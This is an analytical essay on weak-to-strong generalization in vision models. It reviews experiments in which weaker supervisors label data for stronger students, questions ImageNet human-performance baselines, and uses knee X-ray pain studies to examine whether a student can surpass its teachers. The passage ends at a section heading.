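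Image models could be used to test whether students copy mistakes more when the mistakes are easier for them to imitate, because these models differ in how much they have learned from people. People wrote many of CLIP's captions, so it may have learned how people misname things. DINOv2 learned from photographs without labels or captions. If ease of imitation matters, CLIP should copy more of the labellers' mistakes when both models are trained on the same human labels for confusing pictures.

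## Checking that the weaker vision model was the only teacher

Claim (b) is about a student whose supervisor lacks ability and who has had no better teacher. Several vision experiments come fairly close to this by having a weaker model label images for a stronger one. But correct answers can still reach the student in other ways. Researchers may also train the student on ground-truth labels or use them to choose its settings. The student may have learned from people during pretraining, or the weaker model may be labelling images whose correct labels it has already seen.

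### AlexNet and DINO

Burns and colleagues ran one image experiment alongside their work on language and chess. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the task was to name the object in ImageNet photographs. The students were linear probes on the features of two DINO networks, which had learned from photographs without labels.

| Student | AlexNet | Student's score | Ceiling | PGR |
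|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 / 7.1 = 0.58 |
| Probe on DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 / 18.3 = 0.42 |

The second student is more accurate and beats AlexNet by a wider margin, but it has the lower PGR because its ceiling is 11.2 points higher. It fell 10.7 points short of that ceiling, while the first student fell only 3.0 points short of its own. The second student is the better choice as a classifier, but these shortfalls matter more for judging how well weak labels draw out a model's abilities.

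Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Their ViT-B/8 student scored 66.8%, compared with 54.9% for AlexNet and a ceiling of 74.5%, which gives a PGR of 0.61. Their ResNet-50 student had a PGR of 0.74, which corresponds to a score of about 62%. That score is only about a point above the original result, but small differences in accuracy have a large effect on the PGR because the ResNet-50 ceiling is less than 8 points above AlexNet.

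AlexNet was almost the only teacher. It learned from ImageNet's training images and then labelled separate ones, and DINO's pretraining gave the students no human names for objects. The true labels may still have influenced the settings. Burns and colleagues say they checked students against the true labels many times while developing their methods, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Jeon and colleagues chose the learning rate and the length of training by the loss on a validation set, but don't say whether its labels were the true ones or AlexNet's.

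This makes the experiment some of the best vision evidence for (b). AlexNet's mistakes come at least partly from its limited abilities, and the students corrected more mistakes than they added. But the scores don't show which mistakes they corrected, so the students may have fixed only the accidental ones, as in the warbler example.

### Weak labels with ground truth added

In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried weak supervision on a much wider range of vision tasks. They report in the abstract that the method "surpasses the outcomes of fine-tuning strong models with whole datasets". If the students had learned only from weak labels, this would mean a PGR above 1. But in most of the experiments, the students learned from both the weak teacher's outputs and the ground truth.

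In seven comparisons, one student learned from the teacher alone and another learned from both. The table shows three of these comparisons, including one on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs.

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Teacher's labels only | Ground truth only (ceiling) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 to ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 66.85% | 74.67% | 80.43% | 80.98% |
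| ResNet-50 to ViT-B, ImageNet | 80.36% | 82.51% | 83.53% | 83.86% |
| Weaker teacher to ViT-B, iNaturalist | 67.42% | 71.99% | 75.28% | 76.03% |

Only the last column supports the abstract. That result is interesting because a teacher that gets a third of new images wrong still slightly improved a student that had all the correct labels. One likely reason is that the teacher gives probabilities rather than single answers, which can show that a picture of a wolf also looks a bit like a husky. But the supervisors in (b) have no ground truth to combine with their own labels.

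The third column is the relevant one for (b), and it gives these PGRs:

- MobileNet-V2 to ResNet-50: (74.67 − 66.85) / (80.43 − 66.85) = 0.58
- ResNet-50 to ViT-B: (82.51 − 80.36) / (83.53 − 80.36) = 0.68
- iNaturalist: (71.99 − 67.42) / (75.28 − 67.42) = 0.58

The other four pairs, all on CIFAR-100, had good PGRs with the teacher alone, between 0.72 and 0.89, but none of the students reached its ceiling.

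The students on CIFAR-100 started from random weights, so no correct labels could have reached them through pretraining. ViT-B was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs, which doesn't require labels either. Correct labels are more likely to have come through the teacher. Guo and colleagues don't describe a separate set of images for the teacher to label, and work of this kind usually trains teacher and student on the same images. A network is normally more accurate on images whose correct labels it has already learned from, so MobileNet's labels were probably more accurate than the 66.85% it scored on new images. If so, some of the mistakes the student seemed to correct were never in its training labels.

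### The smaller tables in the same paper

In all the remaining results, the student also learned from ground-truth labels, and the gains are modest. On CIFAR-100, adding a weaker teacher to those labels improved accuracy by 0.55 to 2.06 points, depending on the teacher-student pair. On ImageNet, two students without pretraining gained about 0.7 points each.

Guo and colleagues also tested few-shot learning, in which a model has to recognise new classes from one or a few examples. In two of the four comparisons at the second stage of training, the supposedly weak teacher had fewer layers than the student but scored higher. One of these teachers scored 66.51%, and its student improved from 65.08% without the teacher to 65.95% with it, so the student was learning from a better model.

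The table for noisy labels shows the smallest gains. The researchers used uniform noise ("symmetric" in the table) and swaps between similar classes, such as cats and dogs ("asymmetric").

| Dataset and noise | Student without the teacher | Student with the teacher | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric | 93.69% | 93.69% | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 96.13% | 96.13% | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | 74.80% | 75.61% | 0.81 |
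| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 78.20% | 78.64% | 0.44 |

Guo and colleagues present the CIFAR-10 results as a sign of robustness, because the other methods they tried made the student slightly worse. That reading is fair, but the results also mean that the weak teacher contributed nothing measurable to the student's top-choice accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Two confidence losses

Guo and colleagues' method is a variation on the confidence term that Burns and colleagues used, which adds a penalty when the student is unsure of its own answer:

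loss = (1 − α) CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's list of probabilities for image x, f_w(x) is the supervisor's label, and f̂(x) is the student's own most likely answer, treated as certain. CE is cross-entropy, which for a definite label is −ln of the probability the student gives that label. The researchers choose α, which sets how much the student's own answer counts.

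Suppose the supervisor labels a husky in snow "wolf", while the student gives "husky" 90% and "wolf" 10%. Without the confidence term, training pushes the student all the way to "wolf". With α at 0.75, the loss is lowest when the student gives "husky" 75%, so it keeps the right answer. With α at 0.4, the student's probability for "husky" falls towards 40%. Once it drops below 50%, the student's most likely answer becomes "wolf", and both terms then push it further towards "wolf".

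The term protects the student's wrong answers just as well as its right ones, so it helps only when the student's initial answers are better than the supervisor's. Choosing α is also a problem, because comparing values by accuracy requires correct answers.

Guo and colleagues replace α with a weight that changes from image to image:

β(x) = exp(CE(f(x), f̂(x))) / [exp(CE(f(x), f̂(x))) + exp(CE(f(x), f̂_w(x)))]

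The new symbol, f̂_w(x), is the supervisor's most likely answer. The idea is that the student should rely on itself when it is confident and on the supervisor when it isn't. However, the printed formula does something different. Since exp(−ln p) is 1/p, it simplifies to

β = p_w / (p_w + p_s)

where p_s is the student's probability for its own top answer and p_w is its probability for the supervisor's. As p_w can't be larger than p_s, β is never above 0.5. For the husky, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1, so the supervisor's wrong label gets 90% of the weight. If the student were less sure and gave "husky" only 55%, β would rise to 0.45. The student's answer therefore counts least when it disagrees most confidently. Putting the other exponential on top would give 0.9 for the husky, which fits the description much better, so this may simply be a misprint.

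In the five teacher-only comparisons on CIFAR-100, the adaptive version beat the original by 0.2 to 0.4 points. When Jeon and colleagues tried both versions with AlexNet and DINO on ImageNet, the original did slightly better. It raised the student's accuracy from 66.8% to 68.3%, while the adaptive version raised it to 67.9%.

### CLIP and the names of things

Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, used small image classifiers to supervise CLIP, which had learned from captioned images. They tested this on six kinds of picture, each with the same 345 classes. The classifiers learned from correct labels and then labelled separate images.

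| Kind of picture | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 67.2% | 73.1% | 74.3% | 0.84 |
| Infographics | 31.7% | 46.1% | 50.8% | 0.75 |
| Paintings | 67.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 0.90 |
| Quick drawings | 46.7% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 0.39 |
| Photographs | 85.1% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 1.29 |
| Sketches | 52.3% | 64.0% | 66.6% | 0.82 |

The PGR of 1.29 for photographs means very little, because the supervisor was only about a quarter of a point below the ceiling. The other scores are mostly high, and the researchers rightly used weakly labelled images to choose their settings. According to the paper, scoring used the whole test set, which is puzzling because 80% of it had already been used for training and tuning. If this isn't a reporting error, the ceiling is probably too high, since the ceiling model had seen the correct labels for most of the images.

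The larger problem is that CLIP had already learned from captions written by people. The method represents each class by a list of numbers called a prototype and assigns each image to the class with the nearest prototype. Each prototype starts as CLIP's encoding of the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the class name. CLIP can therefore classify the images before it trains on any weak labels, but the tables don't include its score at that point. Without that score, we can't tell how much it learned from the weak supervisor.

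There are signs that the students learned little from their supervisors. Li and colleagues tried five supervisors on the clip art, with scores from 51.3% to 69.5%, and the students all scored between 71.8% and 72.5%. PGR was 0.90 for the worst supervisor's student and 0.63 for the best supervisor's, which makes the worst supervisor look like the better teacher. Linear probes on CLIP's image features, which don't start from the class names, varied more, from 65.9% to 71.5%. Li and colleagues also note that CLIP is poor at recognising quick drawings without training, and the student recovered the smallest share of the gap on those drawings.

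CLIP learned to connect pictures with names from captions written by people who could recognise what the pictures showed. Nobody can write such captions for things that no one understands, so a student that does well whoever supervises it is less reassuring than it may sound.

The confidence term did badly in this study. With a linear probe on the infographics, it lowered the student's score to 18.4%, well below the supervisor's 31.7%, while a student trained only to match the supervisor's probabilities got 35.8%. This is probably because many of the probe's early answers were wrong and the term reinforced them.

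*Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) describes using a program that reads the values in a chart as the weak supervisor, along with training examples unrelated to charts. The extra examples keep the student from becoming too specialised, but any improvement could be partly or wholly due to them instead of the weak supervisor.

### Video quality and a ceiling that students can pass

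Video quality is a matter of human perception, so the correct score for a video is an average of people's ratings. In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used each of five existing models trained on such ratings to supervise LLaVA-OneVision, a model that handles images, video and text. The scores below are rank correlations, which reach 1 when a model puts videos in the same order as people. "Familiar" videos resemble those the teachers were trained on, and "unfamiliar" ones include computer games and heavily compressed footage.

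| Teacher | Parameters | Familiar: teacher | Familiar: student | Unfamiliar: teacher | Unfamiliar: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-VQA | 30 million | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.486 | 0.543 |
| DOVER | 58 million | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.519 | 0.549 |
| MinimalisticVQA (VII) | 87 million | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.490 | 0.515 |
| MinimalisticVQA (IX) | 122 million | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.574 | 0.582 |
| Q-Align | 8.2 billion | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.555 | 0.578 |
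| Human ratings (ceiling) | – | – | 0.851 | – | 0.577 |

On familiar videos, the students were about as good as their teachers. On unfamiliar ones, every student did better than its teacher, and two did slightly better than the ceiling model. The ceiling model learned from about 27,000 videos that people had rated, while the other students learned from an equal number of other videos, which the researchers picked from social media for their variety. Because the videos differ as well as the labels, the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than human ones, and a PGR based on it wouldn't measure only the effect of weak supervision.

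One of the weak teachers, Q-Align, is slightly larger than the 8.1-billion-parameter student. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that "weak" is relative, since all five teachers were among the best models available. They tried several strong models as students and reported the best one in their main results. They also used human ratings of test videos to put the teachers' scores on a common scale, which matters when they combine the teachers.

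The full version of their method added several steps to training with a single teacher. With the best single teacher and 200,000 videos, the student scored 0.591 on unfamiliar videos. Combining all five teachers raised this to 0.602. Adding pairs of videos that the researchers had deliberately damaged by different amounts, for example with blur or compression, raised it to 0.650. After a confidence loss and a second round of training on difficult examples, the score reached 0.722.

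Damaging videos is a clever and cheap way to get labels, but it isn't weak supervision in the sense of (b), because the researchers knew which copy they had damaged more, so the labels were correct by construction. They also used these labels to find the pairs that the student got wrong. The biggest improvements came after they added these reliable labels to those from the weak teachers.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

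Jeon and colleagues mainly wanted to see what happens when the supervisor has to label images unlike those it learned from. Their example is a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. AlexNet again supervised linear probes on DINO ViT-B/8, and the PGRs below come from the average scores.

| Images to label | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, familiar | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
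| Wildlife, from cameras in new places | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 0.06 |
| Tissue samples, from a new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 0.03 |
| Satellite images, from a new period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −0.01 |

The student and the ceiling model learned from the same new images and had the same features, so the difference between them comes from the labels. DINO's features were good enough to classify 97.9% of the tissue samples correctly, but training on AlexNet's labels brought out almost none of that ability. The two confidence losses raised average accuracy on the three unfamiliar tasks only slightly, from 46.8% to 47.2% with one and 47.1% with the other.

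Results were similar when Jeon and colleagues altered ImageNet photographs in 19 ways, such as adding noise, fog or blur. The student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19. On photographs with altered contrast, AlexNet was right 9.2% of the time and the ceiling was 52.0%. The student recovered less than 3% of the gap between them.

These are some of the most discouraging vision results for (b), because the students clearly had the ability and training on the labels failed to bring it out. A defender of (b) could reply that AlexNet was not only a weaker model but also hadn't been trained on tissue from the new hospital, and that such training would have improved its labels. That seems right, but it may not be reassuring, because people supervising a superhuman model would often be judging work that is both too hard for them and unlike anything they had seen before.

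Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors. The student first learns from the images on which all the supervisors agree. Training then adjusts how much each supervisor counts, favouring those whose answers the student already assigns high probability. With three AlexNets that differed only in their random starting points, average accuracy on the three tasks rose from 46.8% to 52.0%, compared with an average ceiling of 84.1%. Training usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, even though the student had no correct answers.

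This is encouraging, but Jeon and colleagues' explanation assumes that the supervisors' combined answers resemble those of the best one. If all the supervisors call huskies in snow "wolf", the method will favour whichever does so most consistently. Li and Cai's point about shared errors applies here too, since comparing supervisors can't reveal a mistake they all make.

### When to stop training

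According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), some theories explain the student's advantage over its teacher by assuming that training stops before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. The paper also cites large experiments with language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the advantage, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher.

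Using true labels to decide when to stop training may help a linear probe on ImageNet only a little, but it could considerably help a large network that can learn its supervisor's mistakes in detail.

### A checklist for the tables

1. **Training labels:** Did the student learn from any correct labels? If so, look for a separate result with the weak labels alone.
2. **Fresh images:** Did the supervisor label images that it hadn't already learned the answers to?
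3. **Starting point:** Did the student's pretraining include human labels or captions, and how well did it do before it saw any weak labels?
4. **Supervisor:** Was it really less accurate than the student could be, or only smaller?
5. **Ceiling:** Did the ceiling model use the same network and the same images as the student?
6. **Gap:** How many points separate the supervisor from the ceiling? When there are only a few, small changes in accuracy can produce large changes in PGR.
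7. **Settings and stopping:** Which labels did the researchers use to choose the settings, the best model and the end of training?

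## Checking who decides the right answer

Even a result that passes every item on that checklist depends on a set of correct answers. In most vision benchmarks, people chose those answers by looking at the pictures, so a student that matches them perfectly has done as well as those people did. If the student correctly identifies something they missed, its score goes down.

Suppose no one alive is better at identifying animals than the husky judge, who labels every canine in snow "wolf". The judge's labels for the thousand photographs become the ground truth for a test, which three students take. All three name the other 550 animals correctly.

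| Student | Answers for the 450 canines in snow | Photographs actually right | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | "Wolf" for all of them | 800 | 100% |
| Expert | The right animal for all of them | 1,000 | 80% |
| Muddled student | "Wolf" for all 200 huskies and "husky" for 200 of the 250 wolves | 600 | 80% |

The expert scores 20 points lower than the imitator and the same as the muddled student. No score on this benchmark could show that a student had exceeded the best human judgement, which is the objection to using such benchmarks as evidence for (b).

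ImageNet isn't nearly this bad, because people can name most of the objects in its photographs. But many writers say that machines overtook people on ImageNet in 2015, so it's worth checking which people the machines were compared with.

### The person behind the human score

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported that a combination of six networks had an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, compared with 5.1% for humans. This was top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if any of five guesses per picture matches the label. Guo and colleagues cite the result at the start of their paper on weak supervision as a case of networks surpassing human performance. Korzekwa, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, also counts performance from 2015 onwards as superhuman. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still compares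 the 2015 winning error of 3.57% with about 5% for a trained human.

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report that the human score came from one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images. For each test image, the annotator chose five of the 1,000 categories from a list with 13 example pictures per category. Each image took about a minute on average. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% of 258 images wrong, and in nearly half of those cases had never considered the right category.

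With 1,500 images, the margin of error on 5.1% is about plus or minus 1.1 points, so the networks' lead of 0.16 points could easily be due to chance. The two annotators also tended to make different mistakes. On the 204 images that both of them labelled, both were wrong on only 2.4%, while GoogLeNet, the best network of 2014, was wrong on 4.9%. Counting an image as correct if either person got it right is generous, because it allows ten guesses instead of five, but two people working together could probably have done much better than 5.1%.

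Kaiming He and colleagues cautioned that their result didn't mean machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors in cases that were trivial for people.

A bigger problem with using the result as evidence for (b) is that the networks were compared with an annotator who had not supplied their training labels. The networks learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs, while the annotator had 500 practice images and the examples in the list. Outperforming someone with so much less training is different from outperforming the people who supplied the labels.

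### Quick labels and careful ones

Models have also surpassed the people who supplied the labels, at least in one sense. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) explains that the original annotators saw a picture with one proposed label and said whether it was valid, rather than choosing among the 1,000 categories. An annotator who wasn't told of a better option might well accept "quill" for a feather boa or "passenger car" for a school bus, two mistakes shown in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020).

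Beyer and colleagues therefore had five people judge each doubtful picture again, with up to eight possible labels shown together. The original ImageNet labels matched these new labels better than early networks did, but less well than the best recent networks did. Those recent networks had outdone the process that produced their training labels, as claim (a) would predict. However, ordinary crowd workers corrected the labels when asked a better question, so many of the original mistakes didn't come from a lack of ability.

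The same study found that networks had also learned some quirks of the labelling process. A picture of a desktop computer usually shows a monitor and a keyboard too, and all three are ImageNet categories. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label on 29.9% of the "desktop computer" pictures. Two leading networks matched it on 71.1%. They had apparently learned which of several correct answers the labelling process tended to produce, which raised their official scores.

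Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, gave people a much fairer chance. Five of the researchers studied the categories for weeks, wrote a long guide to the differences between them, and got help from a dog show judge. They then labelled 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 100 examples of each category to refer to, sometimes spending up to 40 minutes on one picture. They were scored on multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess per picture and accepts any label that reviewers have approved for it. All five people were more accurate than the models of early 2015, by 3% to 9%, and the best person also beat the best model of 2020.

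Models overtook that person two years later. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) compared newer models with the best labeller's answers on the same photographs. The 2020 scores below use slightly older labels.

| Photographs | Best human | Best model in 2020 | Best model in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.4% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| Objects | 99.0% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
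| Animals and other organisms | 95.4% | – | 98.4% |

A model has beaten the best individual, though not on objects. But a panel of five people decided which answers were right, so no model could score higher than the panel. Its members discussed every picture they disagreed on, and sometimes one of them found evidence the others had missed. When they reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by one large model, they decided that 44% either weren't clearly mistakes or resulted from faulty labels. In one case the model had labelled a yellow car "taxi". The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found that the city's taxis looked just like the car.

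This is a partial answer to the objection. A student can give a better answer than people would have given unaided, and people can sometimes confirm it afterwards. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained annotators accepted or incorporated GPT-4o's answer about half the time on a set of difficult pictures where it had disagreed with them. The limit of human judgement is therefore higher than any one person's unaided score, but people still have to be able to recognise the better answer when they see it. The judge who mistakes huskies in snow for wolves could not do this, and would still mistake the expert's 200 huskies for wolves on a second look.

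### Working with an answer key

Researchers could measure the 74.9% ceiling for a probe on DINO's features only because people could label the ImageNet photographs. They could not measure such a ceiling for a task beyond everyone's ability.

Known answers also let researchers tune their methods, as Burns and colleagues did. Without those answers, the natural substitute is to measure how often the student agrees with its supervisor. A developer using that measure would count any closer copying of the supervisor as progress, and would choose a student that imitates the supervisor over one that is more often right.

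The most serious consequence is that a mistake doesn't lower the score if the student and the answer key share it. Researchers who correct ImageNet's labels usually look for disagreements, so they can miss these mistakes. Beyer and colleagues didn't recheck about half of the 50,000 validation pictures, because all the models they used for suggestions agreed with the original label. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that their panel never reviewed a picture if every model gave the same wrong answer as the label.

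How much this matters depends on how often an agreed answer is wrong. In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues put the share of wrong labels at 0.3% after inspecting the errors that GoogLeNet and their first annotator made. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set from scratch, they found about 12% of the labels wrong, including 3.8% on pictures that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The two teams looked at different pictures and had different standards, so we can't attribute the whole difference to shared mistakes. But Volkov and colleagues also looked at pictures on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer, and their annotators judged that answer wrong in nearly 5% of cases.

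The new labels also changed how some models compared. EVA-02, which learned from ImageNet's labels, scored 91.3% on the original validation labels, compared with 72.5% for GPT-5.4. On 2,763 pictures with a single label that differed from the original one, EVA-02 was right only 35.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 46.1% of the time. EVA-02 may have learned some of the original annotators' habits. (The annotators could see suggestions from models during the relabelling, which may have favoured models like GPT-5.4.)

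### Why researchers hide answers they know

Defenders of weak-to-strong experiments can reply that any test of (b) has to work this way. Testing whether a student has surpassed its supervisor requires someone who knows the right answers and keeps them from both. Burns and colleagues compare their set-up to "sandwiching", a proposal that has people without expertise supervise a model and then relies on experts' knowledge to check how well it did.

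This reply is good as far as it goes. When AlexNet supervised a probe on DINO's features, people had the correct labels, but the probe didn't learn from them. If the researchers hadn't used those labels to choose settings, the result would have been the same on a task that no human could do. So the existence of human answers is no reason to dismiss such an experiment.

But every hidden answer comes from a person who could do the task, so the test can't distinguish a student that aims at the truth, like the direct translator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, from one that aims at whatever a careful expert would say. Both would surpass AlexNet, and both would get a perfect score wherever the experts are right. Their answers would differ only on questions that the experts get wrong, and there the official score would favour the student that copies the experts. People who expect superhuman models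 to learn the truth should therefore predict the same benchmark results as people who expect them to learn expert opinion.

Hiding the answers during the experiment also doesn't remove good human answers from the pretraining data. Burns and colleagues add that superhuman knowledge might exist in a model only in a form that is harder to draw out.

### Answers that don't come from the picture

Some image tasks have an independent truth, meaning a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the image. A biopsy, or a diagnosis two years later, can settle whether a shadow on a scan was cancer. A GPS reading can settle where someone took a photograph. People may still be involved, but a pathologist examining a biopsy is looking at tissue, not the scan. We can score both the human judges and the student against an independent truth, so a student that surpasses the judges scores higher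 than they do.

Even ImageNet has a few answers of this kind. Volkov and colleagues found a picture of a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" that a non-expert could hardly tell from a sidewinder, an American species. They searched for the picture online and traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah. This confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder, which the annotators could not have established as confidently from the photograph alone.

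The dog labels are a more important example. Shankar and colleagues consider them high in quality because they come from the descriptions posted with the photographs online, which the dog's owner often wrote. An owner usually knows the breed without having to guess from a photograph. This may be one reason models have such a clear lead over people on animals. The lead is probably real, but the models also learned from the labels of owners, who often knew the breeds better than the people the models outperformed.

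### Knee X-rays and pain

In a better example, from medicine, researchers could compare doctors' grades with something the doctors didn't decide. Osteoarthritis is a disease that wears down joints. Radiologists commonly grade its severity in the knee on the five-grade Kellgren–Lawrence scale, using visible signs such as a narrowed gap between the bones. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain on average than other patients with the same grade. Either the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades miss something inside it.

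Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training a network to predict a patient's own pain score for a knee directly from an X-ray of that knee. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* gives the details. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and evaluated it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 others. The network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, so doctors' judgements played some part in its training.

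To compare the two measures, the researchers asked how much of the difference in pain between racial groups remained among patients with equally severe disease. If a measure of severity captures the cause of the extra pain, the difference should shrink among patients whom the measure rates the same. According to slides published by the National Academies, the difference shrank by 9% with the radiologists' grades and by 43% with the network's predictions, or 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8).

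Results were similar for other groups. HealthITAnalytics' *Deep Learning Approach May Reduce Knee Pain Disparities* reports that the radiologists' grades accounted for 16% of the difference in pain by income and 8% of the difference by education. According to the slides, the network accounted for 2.0 and 3.6 times as much, or about 30% in both cases. Another review, *Assessing Pain Research*, says the network predicted patients' pain 61% better than traditional measures.

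Reported pain is an imperfect standard, because two people with identical knees may report it differently. But the network had only the X-ray, so the image must contain information about pain that the radiologists' grades leave out. In the notation used for the husky judge, the grades depend on φ(x), and φ omits something that matters more for some groups of patients than for others. Trained specialists were making a systematic error, and researchers found it only because they could compare the grades with patients' reports. If they had scored the network against the radiologists' grades, they would have counted much of the information it added about pain as error.

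### Who taught the model that beat the doctors

This network surpassed radiologists' grades after training on answers that, in effect, came from patients. Claim (b) is about a student that learns only from the radiologists and then surpasses them. News reports often describe both as AI outperforming doctors, but only the student in claim (b) is weakly supervised.

Health Imaging's *AI model ‘cuts out the middleman’ to predict knee replacement risk* describes another network that learned from outcomes. A team at New York University trained it to predict directly which patients would go on to have a knee replaced, and it did better than traditional grading systems in a test on more than 700 patients. A radiologist who commented on the study explained that earlier networks had learned to assign Kellgren–Lawrence grades, which doctors could then use to predict surgery. (Surgery is a less independent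 truth than pain, since doctors usually look at the X-rays before deciding to operate.)

Health Imaging's *Neural network stages knee osteoarthritis on x-rays better than MSK radiologists* describes one of the networks that learned to assign grades. Thomas and colleagues trained it on 32,116 knee X-rays that a group of experts had already graded, and compared it with two specialist radiologists on 50 images. If the test measures agreement with that group, a network trained on the group's grades has an advantage. It may be more consistent than the two specialists, which would be useful in a hospital, but that doesn't mean it grades knee osteoarthritis better than the experts whose grades it learned from.

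| The network learned from | The correct answers come from | What beating the doctors would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' grades | Experts' grades | It matches those experts more closely than other doctors do |
| Patients' outcomes | Patients' outcomes | The X-ray contains information that the doctors' grades leave out |
| Doctors' grades | Patients' outcomes | It has surpassed its own teachers |

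Only the last row bears directly on (b). The published figures for pain belong in the row above it, because they compare radiologists' grades with a network trained on pain scores. They don't measure how well a network trained only on the grades would do, although the same patients' records contain all the data needed to test this.

Such a student network may well show some improvement even if (b) is false. It could average out radiologists' careless mistakes, and it could express severity as 2.6 where a radiologist has to choose between 2 and 3. The improvement would support (b) only if the student picked up the painful features that the grades leave out, and nothing in its labels would train it to do that.

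## Measuring what pretraining contributes

A student that learned only from the radiologists' grades could still pick up the painful features if earlier training had made them easy to find. The grades would only have to agree with those features often enough for the student to learn to predict them. The same might be true of human labels for a superhuman model, which is the best reason to think vision results bear on (b). Whether this happens depends on the student's pretrained prior, meaning what its earlier training makes easy to learn from a new, poor signal.

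### Labels that only have to point

Burns and colleagues found some support for this idea when they prompted models with a few worked examples instead of fine-tuning them. With the largest models, five correct examples did about as well as fine-tuning on ground truth on many of the seven language tasks. Five examples are far too few to teach science or ethics, so they probably did little more than identify the task. When the weak model labelled the five examples, accuracy fell, but the largest students still roughly matched or beat students given ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels.

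By a rough calculation, this might take only a few dozen labels. Suppose a model clearly represents 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no concepts, and a supervisor's labels are right about one of them 80% of the time. Picking that concept out of the 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. Each label provides 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, so the theoretical minimum is about 36 labels.

The same labels also favour a perfect imitation of the supervisor over the truth. In the earlier calculation, the difference is 0.72 bits per label, or 26 bits after 36 labels. So the argument works only if pretraining has made the true concept easier to find than the supervisor's version, in this case by more than 26 bits.

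### A picture with two features

Suppose a pretrained network turns each photograph of a husky or a wolf into two numbers. The first describes the animal's head and tail, and is close to −2 for huskies and +2 for wolves. The second describes the background, and is close to −1 for grass and +1 for snow. If we plot the first number across the page and the second up it, the photographs form four clumps:

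| | Grass (−1) | Snow (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies (−2) | 80 | 20 |
| Wolves (+2) | 20 | 80 |

A linear probe draws a straight line across this plot and calls everything on one side "husky" and everything on the other side "wolf".

Suppose first that the supervisor mislabels 20 huskies and 20 wolves, scattered at random through the clumps. A vertical line at zero disagrees with 40 of the 200 labels. To agree with a mislabelled husky, the line would have to move in among the huskies, where most of the labels are correct. If it moved far enough to put ten huskies on the wolf side, it would agree with about two labels it had missed but disagree with about eight it had matched, raising the total to about 46 disagreements. The probe therefore ends up close to the vertical line and classifies nearly all 200 animals correctly, even though only 80% of the labels are correct.

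If the husky judge labels the same photographs, it calls every animal in snow a wolf and every animal on grass a husky, and it also gets 40 wrong. The vertical line still fails to match 40 labels, but a horizontal line between grass and snow matches them all, so the probe that fits the labels best copies every mistake.

The probe may not go straight to that line, however. Suppose it starts with all its weights at zero and learns by reducing its squared error in small steps. Write a for the size of the first number (here 2) and b for the size of the second (here 1). After the first few steps, the probe's score for a photograph is proportional to

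0.6a² × animal + b² × background

where "animal" is −1 for a husky and +1 for a wolf, and "background" is −1 for grass and +1 for snow. The 0.6 is the correlation between the judge's labels and the truth (80% right minus 20% wrong). A husky in snow scores −2.4 + 1 = −1.4, so the probe calls it a husky. At this stage, all 200 answers are right, even though the judge was wrong about 40 of them. With more training, the weight on the background keeps growing and the weight on the animal shrinks away, until the probe agrees with the judge about everything.

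If a and b were equal, the background would be ahead from the start, by 1 to 0.6. Pretraining sets a and b. Burns and colleagues call a concept "salient" if it stands out inside a model, which in this example means that a is large.

### A pull towards the truth that runs out

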